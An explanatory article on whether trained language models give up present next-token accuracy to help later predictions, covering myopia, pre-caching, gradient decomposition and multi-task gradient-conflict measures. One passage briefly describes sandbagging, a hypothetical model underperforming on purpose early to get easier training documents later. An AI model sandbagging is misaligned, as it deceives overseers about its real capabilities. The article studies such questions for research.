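# Do trained models sacrifice present performance to serve future objectives?

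## What would count as giving up present accuracy for later gain

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. The pieces are tokens, which are whole words or parts of words. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of its probability on "Paris" and spreads the remainder over many thousands of alternatives. Developers begin by training the model on a very large body of existing text, a stage they call pretraining. At every position in a text, the model incurs a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next:

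$$\ell_i = -\log p(x_{i+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_i)$$

This penalty is the next-token loss. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.11 when the true token has a probability of 0.9, 0.69 when it has a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 when it has a probability of 0.01. Training lowers the average loss over all positions, so an improvement at the fortieth token counts exactly as much as the same improvement at the fourth.

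During pretraining, the model receives the true text at every position, whatever it predicted. If it predicted "Lyon" where the text has "Paris", the input at the next position still contains "Paris". This is called teacher forcing, and it means that a prediction never changes what the model has to predict later. When people use the model to write, software draws a token from the predicted probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so a prediction can affect what comes later.

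Most large language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. At each position in the text, each layer computes a hidden state, a vector of numbers, and the final hidden state at a position yields the probabilities for the next token. Information passes between positions through attention. Each hidden state produces a "key" and a "value", and a later position compares its own "query" with the keys of earlier positions to take a weighted average of their values. No position can read from a later one. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (Monea, Godey and colleagues, 2026) explains that a hidden state therefore has two jobs, helping to compute the present prediction and supplying the keys and values that every later position reads.

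Training adjusts the network's parameters by gradient descent. The gradient measures how much the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly, and each step moves all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation computes the gradient through everything that contributed to a prediction, including attention. So if the tenth position attends to the third and predicts badly, the update also changes how the model computes the third position's hidden state. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) therefore asks whether a model prepares information for later positions at the expense of its performance at the current one.

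### Three different sacrifices

The plainest reading of the question concerns computation. A transformer does a fixed amount of processing per token, and its hidden states have a fixed size, so preparing for later tokens may leave less capacity for predicting the current one. A commenter on the forum post *‘Simulator’ framing and confusions about LLMs* described this as a "halfhearted effort" at the current token and gave induction heads as the example. These are attention components, common in transformers, that continue a phrase the text has used before. Suppose a text mentions "Marta Kowalczyk" and, some pages later, "Marta" again, with each name a single token. To complete the name, an induction head has to find an earlier position whose preceding token was "Marta". It can do this only if another component, a previous-token head, has recorded at "Kowalczyk" that the token just before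 it was "Marta". That record does little to help predict the word after "Kowalczyk". Wu and colleagues call this sort of preparation pre-caching, which means computing features at a position because later positions will need them, even if they do not help the present prediction.

A sacrifice in output would be stranger. The model would work out a good estimate of the next token but give a less accurate one because of what that token would lead to. For example, if two continuations were equally probable but one led to a passage that was easier to predict, a model that steered would give that one a higher probability. A commenter called porby, in the same discussion, distinguished "myopic perception" from "myopic action" and held that GPT-style models have only myopic action. porby at first thought that all of these models' computation about later tokens served the current prediction. The remark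 about halfhearted effort was a reply to that, and porby accepted that a model can use computation for other purposes and still output its best estimate.

A model trained with teacher forcing has no reason to steer, because shading its predictions would raise its current loss without changing what comes later. Fine-tuning on completions the model wrote itself may give it one. Murphy and Kinniment (2022) make this point in *Steering Behaviour* about reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people's ratings of whole answers drive the updates.

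The question can also mean deliberate underperformance to serve a goal outside the task, which researchers call sandbagging. The forum post *Non-myopia stories* gives a small hypothetical example in which a training procedure chooses a model's next documents based on its results so far. The model might then do badly on purpose at first to get easier documents later.

This differs from pre-caching in where the gain falls. Carlsmith (2023), in *Two concepts of an "episode"*, defines the "incentivized episode" as the span of time over which training directly punishes a model for failing to optimise. He warns against assuming that this span is one token for a next-token predictor, because transformer training also rewards a model for allocating its resources to later tokens. Ordinary training therefore rewards a model for preparing for the end of the paragraph, but not for failing an exam to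 influence the choice of the next one. Anyone who thinks a model is doing the latter has to explain where such a goal came from.

### Three senses of myopia

Much of the debate on this question took place on AI-safety forums, under the heading of myopia. The hope was that a system indifferent to anything beyond its next prediction would have no motive to deceive its trainers for a later advantage. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* (janus, July 2023) did the most to distinguish the senses of the word. The Alignment Forum lists the pseudonymous janus as the author, but the post's acknowledgements thank janus for reviewing it, and a closing note credits a human with the ideas and GPT-4 with most of the text, under human selection and editing.

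In the post's terms, cognitive myopia means not thinking about the future at all. Pretraining does not favour it, because thinking ahead often helps predict the current token. For example, working out how the opponent would respond helps a model predict the next move in a chess game record.

Value myopia, or prediction myopia, means that only the accuracy of the next prediction counts. Pretraining does not favour this either, because gradients flow through attention and so shape earlier computation to be useful to later positions, a point Wu and colleagues later built on. From this janus concluded that a model "can and will implicitly sacrifice next-token prediction accuracy" for accuracy on later tokens. Janus predicted that the model would trade the two efficiently. On easy tokens it should use most of its computation to prepare for later ones, and if it can predict that a hard problem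 is coming, it should work on the problem in the background while it predicts the words in between.

A consequence-blind model chooses without regard to the effects of its choices. Pretraining on human text favours this property, since the text already exists and no prediction can alter it. The post adds that this argument weakens as text written by language models enters the training data, and that a myopic training goal cannot guarantee a myopic model.

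The three senses correspond fairly well to what a model might be doing. A model without cognitive myopia has look-ahead, meaning its hidden states contain information about later tokens. A model without value myopia may be making a sacrifice in computation. Steering the text, which is a sacrifice in output, and sandbagging both require a model that is not consequence-blind.

The claim that models "can and will" make the trade has a good argument for "can" but much less support for "will". janus's main illustration comes from interpretability research, which found that models retrieve facts about a noun as soon as it appears. On reading "The Eiffel Tower", a model begins to retrieve the tower's location, although the next token is almost certainly "is". But if "is" was almost certain, the model had hardly any accuracy to lose. The example shows computation going to later tokens when the present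 one needed little, but it doesn't show a loss of present accuracy. The post's other evidence is a set of informal training runs, reported without numbers.

### The objection from capacity

Commenting on janus's post, David Krueger asked whether a model with infinite capacity would still trade present accuracy for later gain, and asked for a simple example if so. Caspar Oesterheld answered that it would not, and that janus was probably not claiming it would. On Oesterheld's reading, some intermediate computations help predict both the next token and, say, the twentieth, and one has to be prioritised over the other only because capacity is limited.

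The mathematics of the loss supports this reading. A commenter under Murphy and Kinniment's post made the essential observation, which is that a model does best on a proper loss by stating the true probabilities, so that greedy and far-sighted prediction come to the same thing. Minus the log probability is a proper loss. Write $q$ for the true distribution of the next token given the text so far, and $p$ for the model's. The expected loss at position $i$ is then

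$$\mathbb{E}[\ell_i] = H(x_{i+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)\right]$$

The entropy $H$ is the unpredictability of the text, which no model can reduce. The second term measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is zero when they match. Matching them at the fourth position doesn't prevent the model from matching them at the fortieth. A model large enough to match them everywhere would minimize the loss at every position at once, without giving up accuracy at one position to gain it at another.

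The objection narrows janus's claim but does not refute it, because real models are finite. Whether a sacrifice occurs depends on how tight the limits are for a given model, position and kind of text, and this has to be measured.

Oesterheld also gave a toy model that shows where the conflict arises. The data are triplets $(x, z_1, z_2)$, and the task is to predict $z_1$ from $x$, then $z_2$ from $x$ and $z_1$. An encoder $f$ turns $x$ into an internal representation $y = f(x)$. One predictor, $g_1$, predicts $z_1$ from $y$, and another, $g_2$, predicts $z_2$ from $y$ and the true $z_1$, as in teacher forcing. Training adjusts $g_1$ using only the loss on $z_1$ and $g_2$ using only the loss on $z_2$, but it adjusts the shared encoder $f$ using gradients from both losses.

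The predictor $g_1$ is trained only to predict $z_1$ well. Oesterheld illustrates this with Fibonacci numbers. Let $z_1$ be the tenth Fibonacci number, 55, and $z_2$ the eleventh, 89, and suppose $g_2$ is too weak to compute 89 unaided. In principle, $g_1$ could help by answering 55.0000000000034, with the ninth number, 34, hidden in the decimals for $g_2$ to add to 55. Training will not produce this trick, because $g_2$ receives the true $z_1$ rather than $g_1$'s answer. Even if $g_2$ did receive that answer, the updates to $g_1$ would not depend on the loss on $z_2$. The trick would make $g_1$ less accurate, so it would soon disappear in training.

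The encoder $f$, by contrast, will sometimes give up accuracy on $z_1$ to gain more on $z_2$ if $f$ is small or its output has to be small. For example, let $x$ consist of two independent fair coin flips, A and B. Suppose $z_1$ agrees with A 80 per cent of the time, $z_2$ always agrees with B, and $f$ can pass on only one bit.

| What the encoder passes on | Expected loss on $z_1$ | Expected loss on $z_2$ | Total |
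|---|---|---|---|
| Flip A | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.19 |
| Flip B | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Both flips (two bits) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

Training on the total loss favours passing on B. The model then guesses $z_1$ no better than chance, although an encoder of the same size could have lowered the loss on $z_1$ by 0.19. If the encoder could pass on a second bit, the conflict would disappear. In either case, $g_1$ makes the best prediction it can from its input. In a transformer, the encoder corresponds to the computation that feeds both the present prediction and the keys and values for later positions.

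### Why look-ahead is not enough

There is plenty of evidence that models represent later tokens, and people often cite it to argue that models are not myopic. In the comments on Murphy and Kinniment's post, gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, gave the example of English articles, where the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the next word. When the prompt described a fierce orange predator from India in a zoo, GPT-3 preferred "a", as in "a tiger". When it described a clever orange ape from Indonesia, the odds moved to about 55 to 45, which gwern attributed to real uncertainty among writers over "a orangutan" and "an orangutan". The comparison is rough because, as gwern conceded, the prompts differed in other ways too, but the model still seemed to be inferring the animal before it chose the article.

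Kinniment replied that this was not evidence of non-myopia in the sense their post used, because a model can predict later tokens purely to get the next one right. The post used the same example to show the difference. Inferring "orangutan" improves the prediction of "an", whereas a non-myopic model would predict "an" less well in order to predict "orangutan" better.

The features a model computes for its present prediction may happen to be the ones later positions need. Wu and colleagues call this possibility breadcrumbs. For example, knowing a sentence's topic helps predict nearly every word in it. This kind of look-ahead does not reduce present accuracy, and it can arise even if training did not optimize for it.

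Even true pre-caching may not reduce present accuracy. A feature can be useless for the next token but take up capacity that would otherwise go unused, as the lookup of the Eiffel Tower's location perhaps does. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that, on one synthetic task, hidden computation carried a comparatively large amount of information about tokens well beyond the next, and takes this to reflect "deliberate allocation of capacity toward future outputs". That interpretation goes further than the data, because the experiment did not measure how much the same capacity would have improved the present prediction.

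Look-ahead is also not a reliable sign of pre-caching. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) examined features inside Google's language model Gemma 2. The features that contributed most to predicting later tokens tended to be those that influenced the immediate next token more heavily.

### Could the model have done better now?

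To show that a model sacrifices present accuracy, one therefore has to show both that it could have done better now and that doing so would have made its later predictions worse. A model that could not have done better gave nothing up. If it could have done better without harming later predictions, the shortfall is ordinary imperfection.

To claim that a model could have done better on its present task, we need something to compare it with, and the right comparison depends on the kind of sacrifice. For a sacrifice in computation, we compare the model with one of the same size but different parameters. In the one-bit encoder example, that would be an encoder that passes on A. For a sacrifice in output, we compare the model's stated probabilities with those supported by the information in its hidden states. For sandbagging, we compare the model's performance with its performance on the same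 task when the outside goal is no longer at stake.

Wu and colleagues define the computational version exactly. They give each position its own parameters and hold those of the earlier positions fixed. They then optimise position $i$ either for its own loss alone or for its own loss plus all later ones, and in both cases let the later positions adapt as well as they can. Switching from the second objective to the first, short-sighted one changes the present loss by $c_i \le 0$, the myopia bonus, and the later losses by $d_i \ge 0$, the myopia malus. The sum $c_i + d_i$ is never negative, and its total over all positions is the myopia gap, the amount by which the short-sighted model's total loss exceeds that of the best ordinary model. For the coin flips, the bonus is −0.19, the malus 0.69 and the gap 0.50.

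The gap alone doesn't show how much present accuracy a model gives up. A gap of 0.01 might come from a bonus of −0.30 and a malus of 0.31, in which case the ordinary model gives up a great deal at present and gains slightly more later. It might also come from a bonus of −0.01 and a malus of 0.02, in which case the model gives up and gains very little. Distinguishing these cases requires calculating the bonus, which takes a lot of compute because its definition calls for a separate optimisation at each position, and for a transformer each optimisation is a full training run.

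## Splitting the training gradient into a present part and a future part

The gradient takes less compute to obtain than the myopia bonus because training already computes it at every step. It also divides exactly into a part from present predictions and a part from later ones. This division shows where a conflict could arise, but it is easy to overinterpret.

### One copy of the parameters per position

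A transformer uses the same parameters at every position. To work out which position's computation a training signal reaches, Wu and colleagues imagine that each position has its own copy: $\theta_1$ for the first position, $\theta_2$ for the second, and so on up to $\theta_n$. No position can read from a later one, so the loss at position $j$, averaged over many texts, depends only on the first $j$ copies. The total loss is

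$$\ell(\theta_1, \dots, \theta_n) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \ell_j(\theta_1, \dots, \theta_j)$$

In the real model, every copy equals the same $\theta$. By the chain rule, the gradient for $\theta$ is then the sum of the gradients for the separate copies. A small case shows why. The derivative of $\theta^2$ is $2\theta$. If we write the square as $\theta_1\theta_2$, the derivatives for the two copies are $\theta_2$ and $\theta_1$, and these add up to $2\theta$ when the copies are equal. For the total loss, the same step gives

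$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=i}^{n} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j$$

Each term measures how a change in the computation at position $i$ would affect the loss at position $j$. With three positions, the terms form this table:

| | Loss at position 1 | Loss at position 2 | Loss at position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy at position 1 | $\nabla_{\theta_1}\ell_1$ (present) | $\nabla_{\theta_1}\ell_2$ (future) | $\nabla_{\theta_1}\ell_3$ (future) |
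| Copy at position 2 | 0 | $\nabla_{\theta_2}\ell_2$ (present) | $\nabla_{\theta_2}\ell_3$ (future) |
| Copy at position 3 | 0 | 0 | $\nabla_{\theta_3}\ell_3$ (present) |

The entries below the diagonal are zero because the computation at a later position cannot change an earlier loss. The diagonal is the present-loss gradient, the training signal that each position receives from its own next-token loss. Everything above the diagonal is the future-loss gradient, or off-diagonal gradient, which encourages pre-caching. A text of 4,096 tokens has 4,095 terms on the diagonal and about 8.4 million above it, but most of those above it may be tiny, so we cannot tell from the count alone which part is larger.

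Each row of this table adds up to the whole training signal for the computation at one position, and each column adds up to the ordinary gradient of one token's loss. The ordinary gradient of the loss at position 3 includes the updates that make positions 1 and 2 more useful to position 3, so it is not a present-loss gradient. Wu and colleagues note that minimising a single token's loss in the usual way therefore still trains the model to pre-cache for that token.

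Monea and colleagues group the same terms by row. Their loss is an average over the $T-1$ predictions in a text of $T$ tokens, which scales both parts equally:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T-1} \sum_{i=1}^{T-1} \Big[ \underbrace{\nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_i}_{\text{prediction}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j=i+1}^{T-1} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j}_{\text{state}} \Big]$$

The prediction term trains position $i$ to predict the next token, and the state term trains it to supply what later positions read. *Which State Should Prediction Read?* (Kim, 2026) starts from the same two jobs. *AlphaToken* (Liu, Wu and Du, 2026) uses a similar split to choose which response tokens are most worth fine-tuning on. It counts a token's effect as a label, through its own loss, and its effect as context, through the losses of the tokens after it. To save computation, it follows the later losses back through the values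 that attention passes along and ignores the effect on the attention weights.

The gradient of a later loss can reach an earlier position by several routes. For example, the gradient of the loss at position 3 reaches the hidden states at position 1 directly if position 3 attends to position 1, and indirectly if position 3 attends to position 2, which attends to position 1. The entry $\nabla_{\theta_1}\ell_3$ is the sum of both contributions.

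The boundary between present and future also depends on a convention. When position 3 attends to position 1, the key and value weights convert the hidden state at position 1 into a key and a value. Wu and colleagues count this conversion as part of the computation at position 3, so the signal that trains these weights falls on the diagonal. Monea and colleagues describe the state term as covering the preparation of keys and values, which in effect assigns the conversion to position 1 and moves the signal above the diagonal. The two conventions give the same total gradient but different sizes for its future part.

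### Circuit sharing

The table treats each position's parameters as separate, but the model uses the same parameters at every position. An update that helps the model compute something useful at position 40 therefore also changes what it computes at position 4. Rofin and colleagues call this circuit sharing. Because of it, a feature useful at one position can appear at others where it is useless.

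To separate this effect from the others, they pick out one hidden state, at layer $k$ and position $i$, and ask which training signals pass through it. Their tool is the stop-gradient, an operation that lets a value pass forward through the network but blocks the training signal from passing back. Let $\ell_j^{\,\mathrm{sg}}$ be the loss at position $j$ with a stop-gradient at the chosen hidden state. Its value is the same as that of $\ell_j$, but its gradient lacks every contribution that passes through that hidden state. The total gradient then has three parts:

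$$\text{direct} = \nabla_\theta \ell_i - \nabla_\theta \ell_i^{\,\mathrm{sg}}$$

$$\text{pre-cached} = \sum_{j>i} \left( \nabla_\theta \ell_j - \nabla_\theta \ell_j^{\,\mathrm{sg}} \right)$$

$$\text{shared} = \sum_{j} \nabla_\theta \ell_j^{\,\mathrm{sg}}$$

The three parts add up to the ordinary gradient of the total loss because the stop-gradient terms cancel. The direct part comes from the prediction at position $i$, the pre-cached part comes from later predictions that use the chosen hidden state, and the shared part comes from everything that bypasses that state.

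The direct and pre-cached parts of the gradient both reach the parameters through the same hidden state, so each equals the same matrix of derivatives multiplied by its own gradient with respect to that state. We can therefore compare the directions in which the two parts would move the hidden state, instead of comparing vectors with an entry for every model parameter. Rofin and colleagues use this property to attribute features to the different parts of the gradient.

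The three parts do not correspond exactly to regions of the earlier table, because the two-way split concerns all the computation at a position, while the three-way split concerns a single hidden state. If the chosen hidden state is at layer 3 and a later position reads position $i$ at layer 1, the training signal that returns by this route never passes through the chosen state. It therefore counts as shared, although the table would place it in the future-loss gradient. The direct part includes the signal that passes from the loss at position $i$ through the chosen state to earlier positions, which the table would also place above the diagonal.

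One of Rofin and colleagues' synthetic tasks illustrates circuit sharing. Each text begins with ten random tokens, followed by ten tokens drawn from the most frequent of the first ten. Knowing which tokens are most frequent doesn't help predict the next token in the first half, but it is necessary for predicting tokens in the second. Because the same parameters process both halves, a model that learns to identify the most frequent tokens in the second half will tend to do so in the first half as well.

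To remove this influence, Rofin and colleagues trained models with one set of parameters for the first stretch and another for the second. They also trained models with the future-loss gradient blocked, and models with both changes. They tested how well a linear readout could recover the leading token from hidden states in the random stretch. The readout performed worst on models with both changes, and undoing either change improved it. Both circuit sharing and pre-caching can therefore produce a feature at positions where it doesn't help predict the next token.

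Circuit sharing is thus a third explanation for look-ahead, besides pre-caching and breadcrumbs. It also complicates the idea of a sacrifice, because a rule that helps at most positions may use up capacity at a few where it does no good, even if no later position reads the result. The model then predicts less well at those positions than a specialised model could, but it gains a rule that works elsewhere rather than preparation for later tokens.

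However, sharing can only spread a feature that helps the next prediction at some position. If a feature doesn't help at any position, only the future-loss gradient trains the model to compute it. Rofin and colleagues argue that this is why circuits with two attention layers, such as the induction heads that complete "Marta Kowalczyk", depend on pre-caching.

### Two tasks in one network

Given this division of the gradient, we can treat ordinary language modelling as training on two tasks, making the present prediction and preparing for later ones. Monea and colleagues hypothesize that the two "compete when forced through the same computation". Whether they do depends on which features each task needs and how much capacity the network has.

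Both tasks may need the same features, which is the breadcrumbs explanation. In the coin-flip example based on Oesterheld's comment on janus's post, this would happen if $z_1$ and $z_2$ both depended on flip A, so that a single bit served both predictions. When the tasks share features, their gradients point in much the same direction, and improving one task improves the other, as *Deconstructing Multi-Task Active Learning* (2026) notes of aligned tasks in general.

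The tasks may instead need different features while the network has room for both, as with the encoder that can pass on two bits. The future-loss gradient may then be large for much of training because it adds new features, but they don't displace the features used for the present task.

A model sacrifices present performance when the present and future tasks need different features and it doesn't have room for both, as with the one-bit encoder. Real models probably do this in some places and not in others, with the pressure varying across features, positions and layers. Monea and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal account of how a model's capacity, depth or data affects when mixing the two roles hurts, or by how much.

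### A worked example

A single adjustable number is enough to show how the gradients behave under competition. Let $t$ be a parameter in the computation at one position. Suppose the present prediction is best at $t = 0$ and the later ones are best at $t = 1$:

$$\ell_{\text{present}} = t^2, \qquad \ell_{\text{future}} = 3(t-1)^2$$

We measure both losses relative to their best achievable values, so zero means as good as possible, not a perfect prediction. Their gradients are $2t$ and $6(t-1)$.

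| $t$ | Present loss | Future loss | Total | Present gradient | Future gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | −6 |
| 0.75 | 0.5625 | 0.1875 | 0.75 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +2 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 7 | +4 | +6 |

Ordinary training minimises the total loss, $4t^2 - 6t + 3$, which is lowest at $t = 0.75$. The present loss there is 0.5625, although it would be zero at $t = 0$. The total is lowest nearer to $t = 1$, where the future loss is zero, because the future loss rises three times as steeply around its minimum as the present loss does.

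A myopic choice sets $t = 0$. Compared with the joint optimum, this lowers the present loss by 0.5625 but raises the future loss by 2.8125, from 0.1875 to 3. The total loss is therefore 2.25 higher. Wu and colleagues call these changes the bonus (−0.5625), the malus (2.8125) and the gap (2.25).

As the last row of the table shows, both gradients are positive at $t = 2$, so if training starts there, a step that lowers $t$ improves both losses. The gradients agree until $t$ reaches 1 and oppose each other only between 0 and 1, where training ends up. Agreement between the gradients at an early checkpoint therefore does not rule out a sacrifice in the finished model.

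### Why the gradients cancel at the end of training

The gradients of +1.5 and −1.5 at the joint optimum had to be equal and opposite. At a minimum of the total loss, or at any other stationary point, the total gradient is zero. Write $G_{\text{present}}$ for the sum of the diagonal terms and $G_{\text{future}}$ for the sum of the terms above the diagonal. Then

$$G_{\text{present}} + G_{\text{future}} = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad G_{\text{present}} = -G_{\text{future}}$$

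The usual measure of gradient conflict is the cosine of the angle between two gradients. It is +1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. At a stationary point, the cosine between the summed present gradient and the summed future gradient is −1, unless both are zero and the cosine is undefined. Both are zero when training has brought each loss to its own minimum, which is possible when the tasks need the same features or the model has room for different ones.

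Research on multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks, has a more general version of this condition. A solution is Pareto stationary if no small change improves one task without harming another. As *Deconstructing Multi-Task Active Learning* states the condition for two tasks with gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$, there must be some weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 for which

$$\alpha g_1 + (1-\alpha) g_2 = 0$$

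In the worked example, every value of $t$ from 0 to 1 satisfies this condition. At $t = 0.5$, the gradients are +1 and −3, which cancel with $\alpha = 0.75$. The two gradients point in opposite directions at every $t$ strictly between 0 and 1, so their cosine is −1 whichever task the compromise favours. Language-model training adds the losses with equal weight, which selects the compromise at $t = 0.75$.

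*PiKE* (2025) seems to contradict this. It reports that gradient conflicts are rare in large-scale language-model training and that task gradients are usually aligned or close to orthogonal. But its tasks are components of a training data mixture, and its finding concerns models still in training, whose total gradient is not zero. *PiKE* also counts a conflict only when a task's gradient opposes the total gradient. At an exact stationary point the total gradient is zero, so this test would find no conflict.

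The cosine between gradients also depends on the number of tasks. If a thousand gradients of equal length add up to zero, the average cosine between pairs is only about −0.001, because the opposition is spread over many pairs. If just two gradients add up to zero, their cosine is −1. A cosine of −1 between present and future is therefore partly a result of dividing the total into exactly two parts.

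Real training does not satisfy the condition exactly. It usually stops before the gradient reaches zero, and many developers use weight decay, which pulls every parameter towards zero, so the two gradients together must offset that pull instead of cancelling each other. The cancellation also applies only to sums over all positions and texts. In a particular text, the present and future losses may push the hidden state in the same direction at position 4 and in opposite directions at position 9. These differences can persist in a fully trained model because all positions share the same parameters, so training cannot adjust each hidden state separately.

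### The size of the sacrifice

The cosine is −1 at any compromise, so it doesn't measure how much the compromise worsens present predictions. Suppose later predictions were best at $t = 0.1$ instead of 1, so that the future loss was $3(t-0.1)^2$. The joint optimum would move to 0.075, where the gradients are +0.15 and −0.15. Their cosine is still −1, but the present loss is 0.005625, a hundredth of what it was.

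For a quadratic loss, the sacrifice depends on the size of the gradient, $g$, and on the curvature, $h$, which is the second derivative of the loss:

$$\text{sacrifice} = \frac{g^2}{2h}$$

In the original example, the present loss has a gradient of 1.5 and a curvature of 2, so the formula gives a sacrifice of $2.25/4 = 0.5625$. The future loss has an equally large gradient but a curvature of 6, so its sacrifice is only 0.1875. Two gradients that cancel exactly can thus correspond to quite different losses of accuracy. If the present loss had a curvature of 200 instead, its sacrifice would be 0.005625, because a small change in $t$ would reach its minimum.

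Comparing gradient sizes, such as through the ratios Monea and colleagues measured, therefore gives us only part of what we need. Evidence from multi-task learning suggests that we should also be cautious about relying on gradient direction. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) counted the pairs of tasks whose gradients had a negative cosine in each training epoch, and found that the presence or absence of such conflict did not correlate well with how the models performed.

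With many parameters, $g$ becomes a vector and the curvature becomes a matrix $H$ of second derivatives. If the present loss is close to quadratic between the trained model and the nearest present optimum, the sacrifice is approximately

$$\frac{1}{2}\, g^\top H^{-1} g$$

Directions in which the loss is nearly flat can dominate this sum. A gradient component of 0.1 along a direction with curvature 0.01 contributes 0.5, while a component of 1 along a direction with curvature 10 contributes only 0.05. The approximation is also least reliable in these flat directions, because the optimum it predicts lies far from the trained model. $H$ is also very large, with $10^{16}$ entries for a network with 100 million parameters. Wu and colleagues avoid the matrix by training a second network for present prediction alone, with the original model supplying its past hidden states. They use the second network's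 improvement over the original to estimate what they call the local myopia bonus.

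## Measuring conflict between two gradients

Training a second network is expensive. Researchers in multi-task learning have developed cheaper measures that need only the current model's losses and gradients. A model with two parameters is enough to show how they work. Suppose that two task losses both equal 10 at the current parameters and have the gradients

$$g_1 = (1, 0), \qquad g_2 = (-4, 3)$$

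Suppose also that both losses curve sharply along the first parameter, with a second derivative of 20, and not at all along the second.

### Four measures

The cosine, the usual measure, is the inner product of the gradients divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos\phi = \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\|g_1\|\,\|g_2\|}$$

In this example, the cosine is −4/(1 × 5) = −0.8. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) calls two gradients conflicting when their cosine is negative. A small step of size $\eta$ down the first gradient changes the second loss by about $-\eta\, g_1 \cdot g_2$. The step lowers the first loss, and it also lowers the second if the cosine is positive or raises it if the cosine is negative. When the cosine is near zero, the second loss barely changes.

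The main drawback of measuring gradient conflict is that each task needs its own backward pass, whereas ordinary training needs only one for the summed loss. In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) found that computing separate gradients slowed their training from about 12 steps per second to about 5.

The cosine ignores the lengths of the gradients, and in the example $g_2$ is five times as long as $g_1$. One can report this ratio directly or use Yu and colleagues' gradient magnitude similarity:

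$$\Phi = \frac{2\,\|g_1\|\,\|g_2\|}{\|g_1\|^2 + \|g_2\|^2}$$

This measure equals 1 when the gradients have the same length and approaches 0 as one becomes much longer than the other. Here it is 10/26, or about 0.38. It takes almost no extra computation once the gradients are available. When the value is low, the task with the longer gradient largely determines the direction of the summed update. That task does not necessarily have more to gain, because multiplying a loss by ten makes its gradient ten times as long without changing the task.

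The third measure is the distance from Pareto stationarity, which is the length of the shortest weighted average of the gradients:

$$\min_{0 \le \alpha \le 1} \big\|\alpha g_1 + (1-\alpha) g_2\big\|$$

In the example, $\alpha \approx 0.85$ gives the vector (0.26, 0.44), whose length is 0.51. Because this length is not zero, a small enough step against the vector lowers both losses. The calculation requires every task's gradient and a small search over the weights on those gradients. A length near zero can mean the model has reached a trade-off or just that the gradients are short. The gradients (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01) don't conflict, yet they give a length of only 0.007, so this length has to be compared with the gradients' own lengths.

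The fourth measure tries a step and looks at the result. Fifty, Amid and colleagues (2021), in *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning*, developed it to decide which tasks should share a network. They update the shared parameters using task $i$'s gradient, recompute task $j$'s loss on the same batch of data, and compare it with the loss before the step:

$$Z_{i \to j} = 1 - \frac{L_j(\theta - \eta \nabla L_i)}{L_j(\theta)}$$

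A positive score means the step for task $i$ helped task $j$. A score of −0.05 means the step raised task $j$'s loss by 5 per cent. The score reflects step length and curvature, and task 1's effect on task 2 can differ from task 2's effect on task 1. With $\eta = 0.1$, a step for task 1 raises the loss on task 2 by 0.5, a score of −0.05. A step for task 2 raises the loss on task 1 by 2, a score of −0.2. The slopes alone predict a rise of 0.4 in both cases. The actual rises differ because the step for task 2 is longer, so curvature adds more to the loss.

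Each test requires computing a gradient, making a temporary update and running another forward pass. Fifty and colleagues found that testing every tenth step produced task groups as good as those from testing every step, but testing every hundredth step cut the accuracy gain over random grouping from 5.13 to 2.06 per cent. Their method chose better groups than cosine similarity between gradients on a dataset of faces, and equally good ones on a dataset of indoor scenes.

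The scores also depend on the details of training. When Fifty and colleagues trained all 511 possible combinations of nine tasks, they found that halving the batch size or doubling the learning rate could change which tasks belonged together. *Ensemble Prediction of Task Affinity for Efficient Multi-Task Learning* (2026) computes a version of the score from gradient products instead of trial steps. These scores vary so much from step to step that the paper treats averaging them over training as crucial. *Selective Task Group Updates for Multi-Task Optimization* (2025) tracks an approximate score during training to choose which tasks to update together.

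### When conflict does harm

Yu and colleagues expect opposed gradients to cause harm when one is also much longer than the other and the loss curves sharply. The longer gradient then dominates the update, and because of the curvature, the dominant task improves less than its slope predicts while the other task worsens more. Opposition alone is not harmful in their view, since the average gradient is still the right direction for lowering the average loss.

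Their remedy, PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients", changes the gradients only when their cosine is negative. It then removes from each gradient the component that points against the other:

$$g_1' = g_1 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\|g_2\|^2}\, g_2$$

In the example, this gives

$$g_1' = (1, 0) + \tfrac{4}{25}(-4, 3) = (0.36,\ 0.48)$$

The same operation on $g_2$ removes its first component and leaves (0, 3). The projected gradients add up to (0.36, 3.48), whereas the original gradients add up to (−3, 3). The table shows how a step against each sum changes the losses, with curvature included.

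| Step size | Update | Change in loss 1 | Change in loss 2 | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Plain sum | +1.20 | −1.20 | 0 |
| 0.1 | PCGrad | −0.02 | −0.89 | −0.91 |
| 0.01 | Plain sum | +0.039 | −0.201 | −0.162 |
| 0.01 | PCGrad | −0.003 | −0.090 | −0.093 |

With the larger step, the plain update improves task 2 exactly as much as it worsens task 1, so the total loss doesn't change. PCGrad avoids the steep direction and improves both tasks. With the smaller step, the plain update still harms task 1, but it lowers the total loss more than PCGrad does. The conflict therefore slows progress on the total loss only when the step is large given the curvature.

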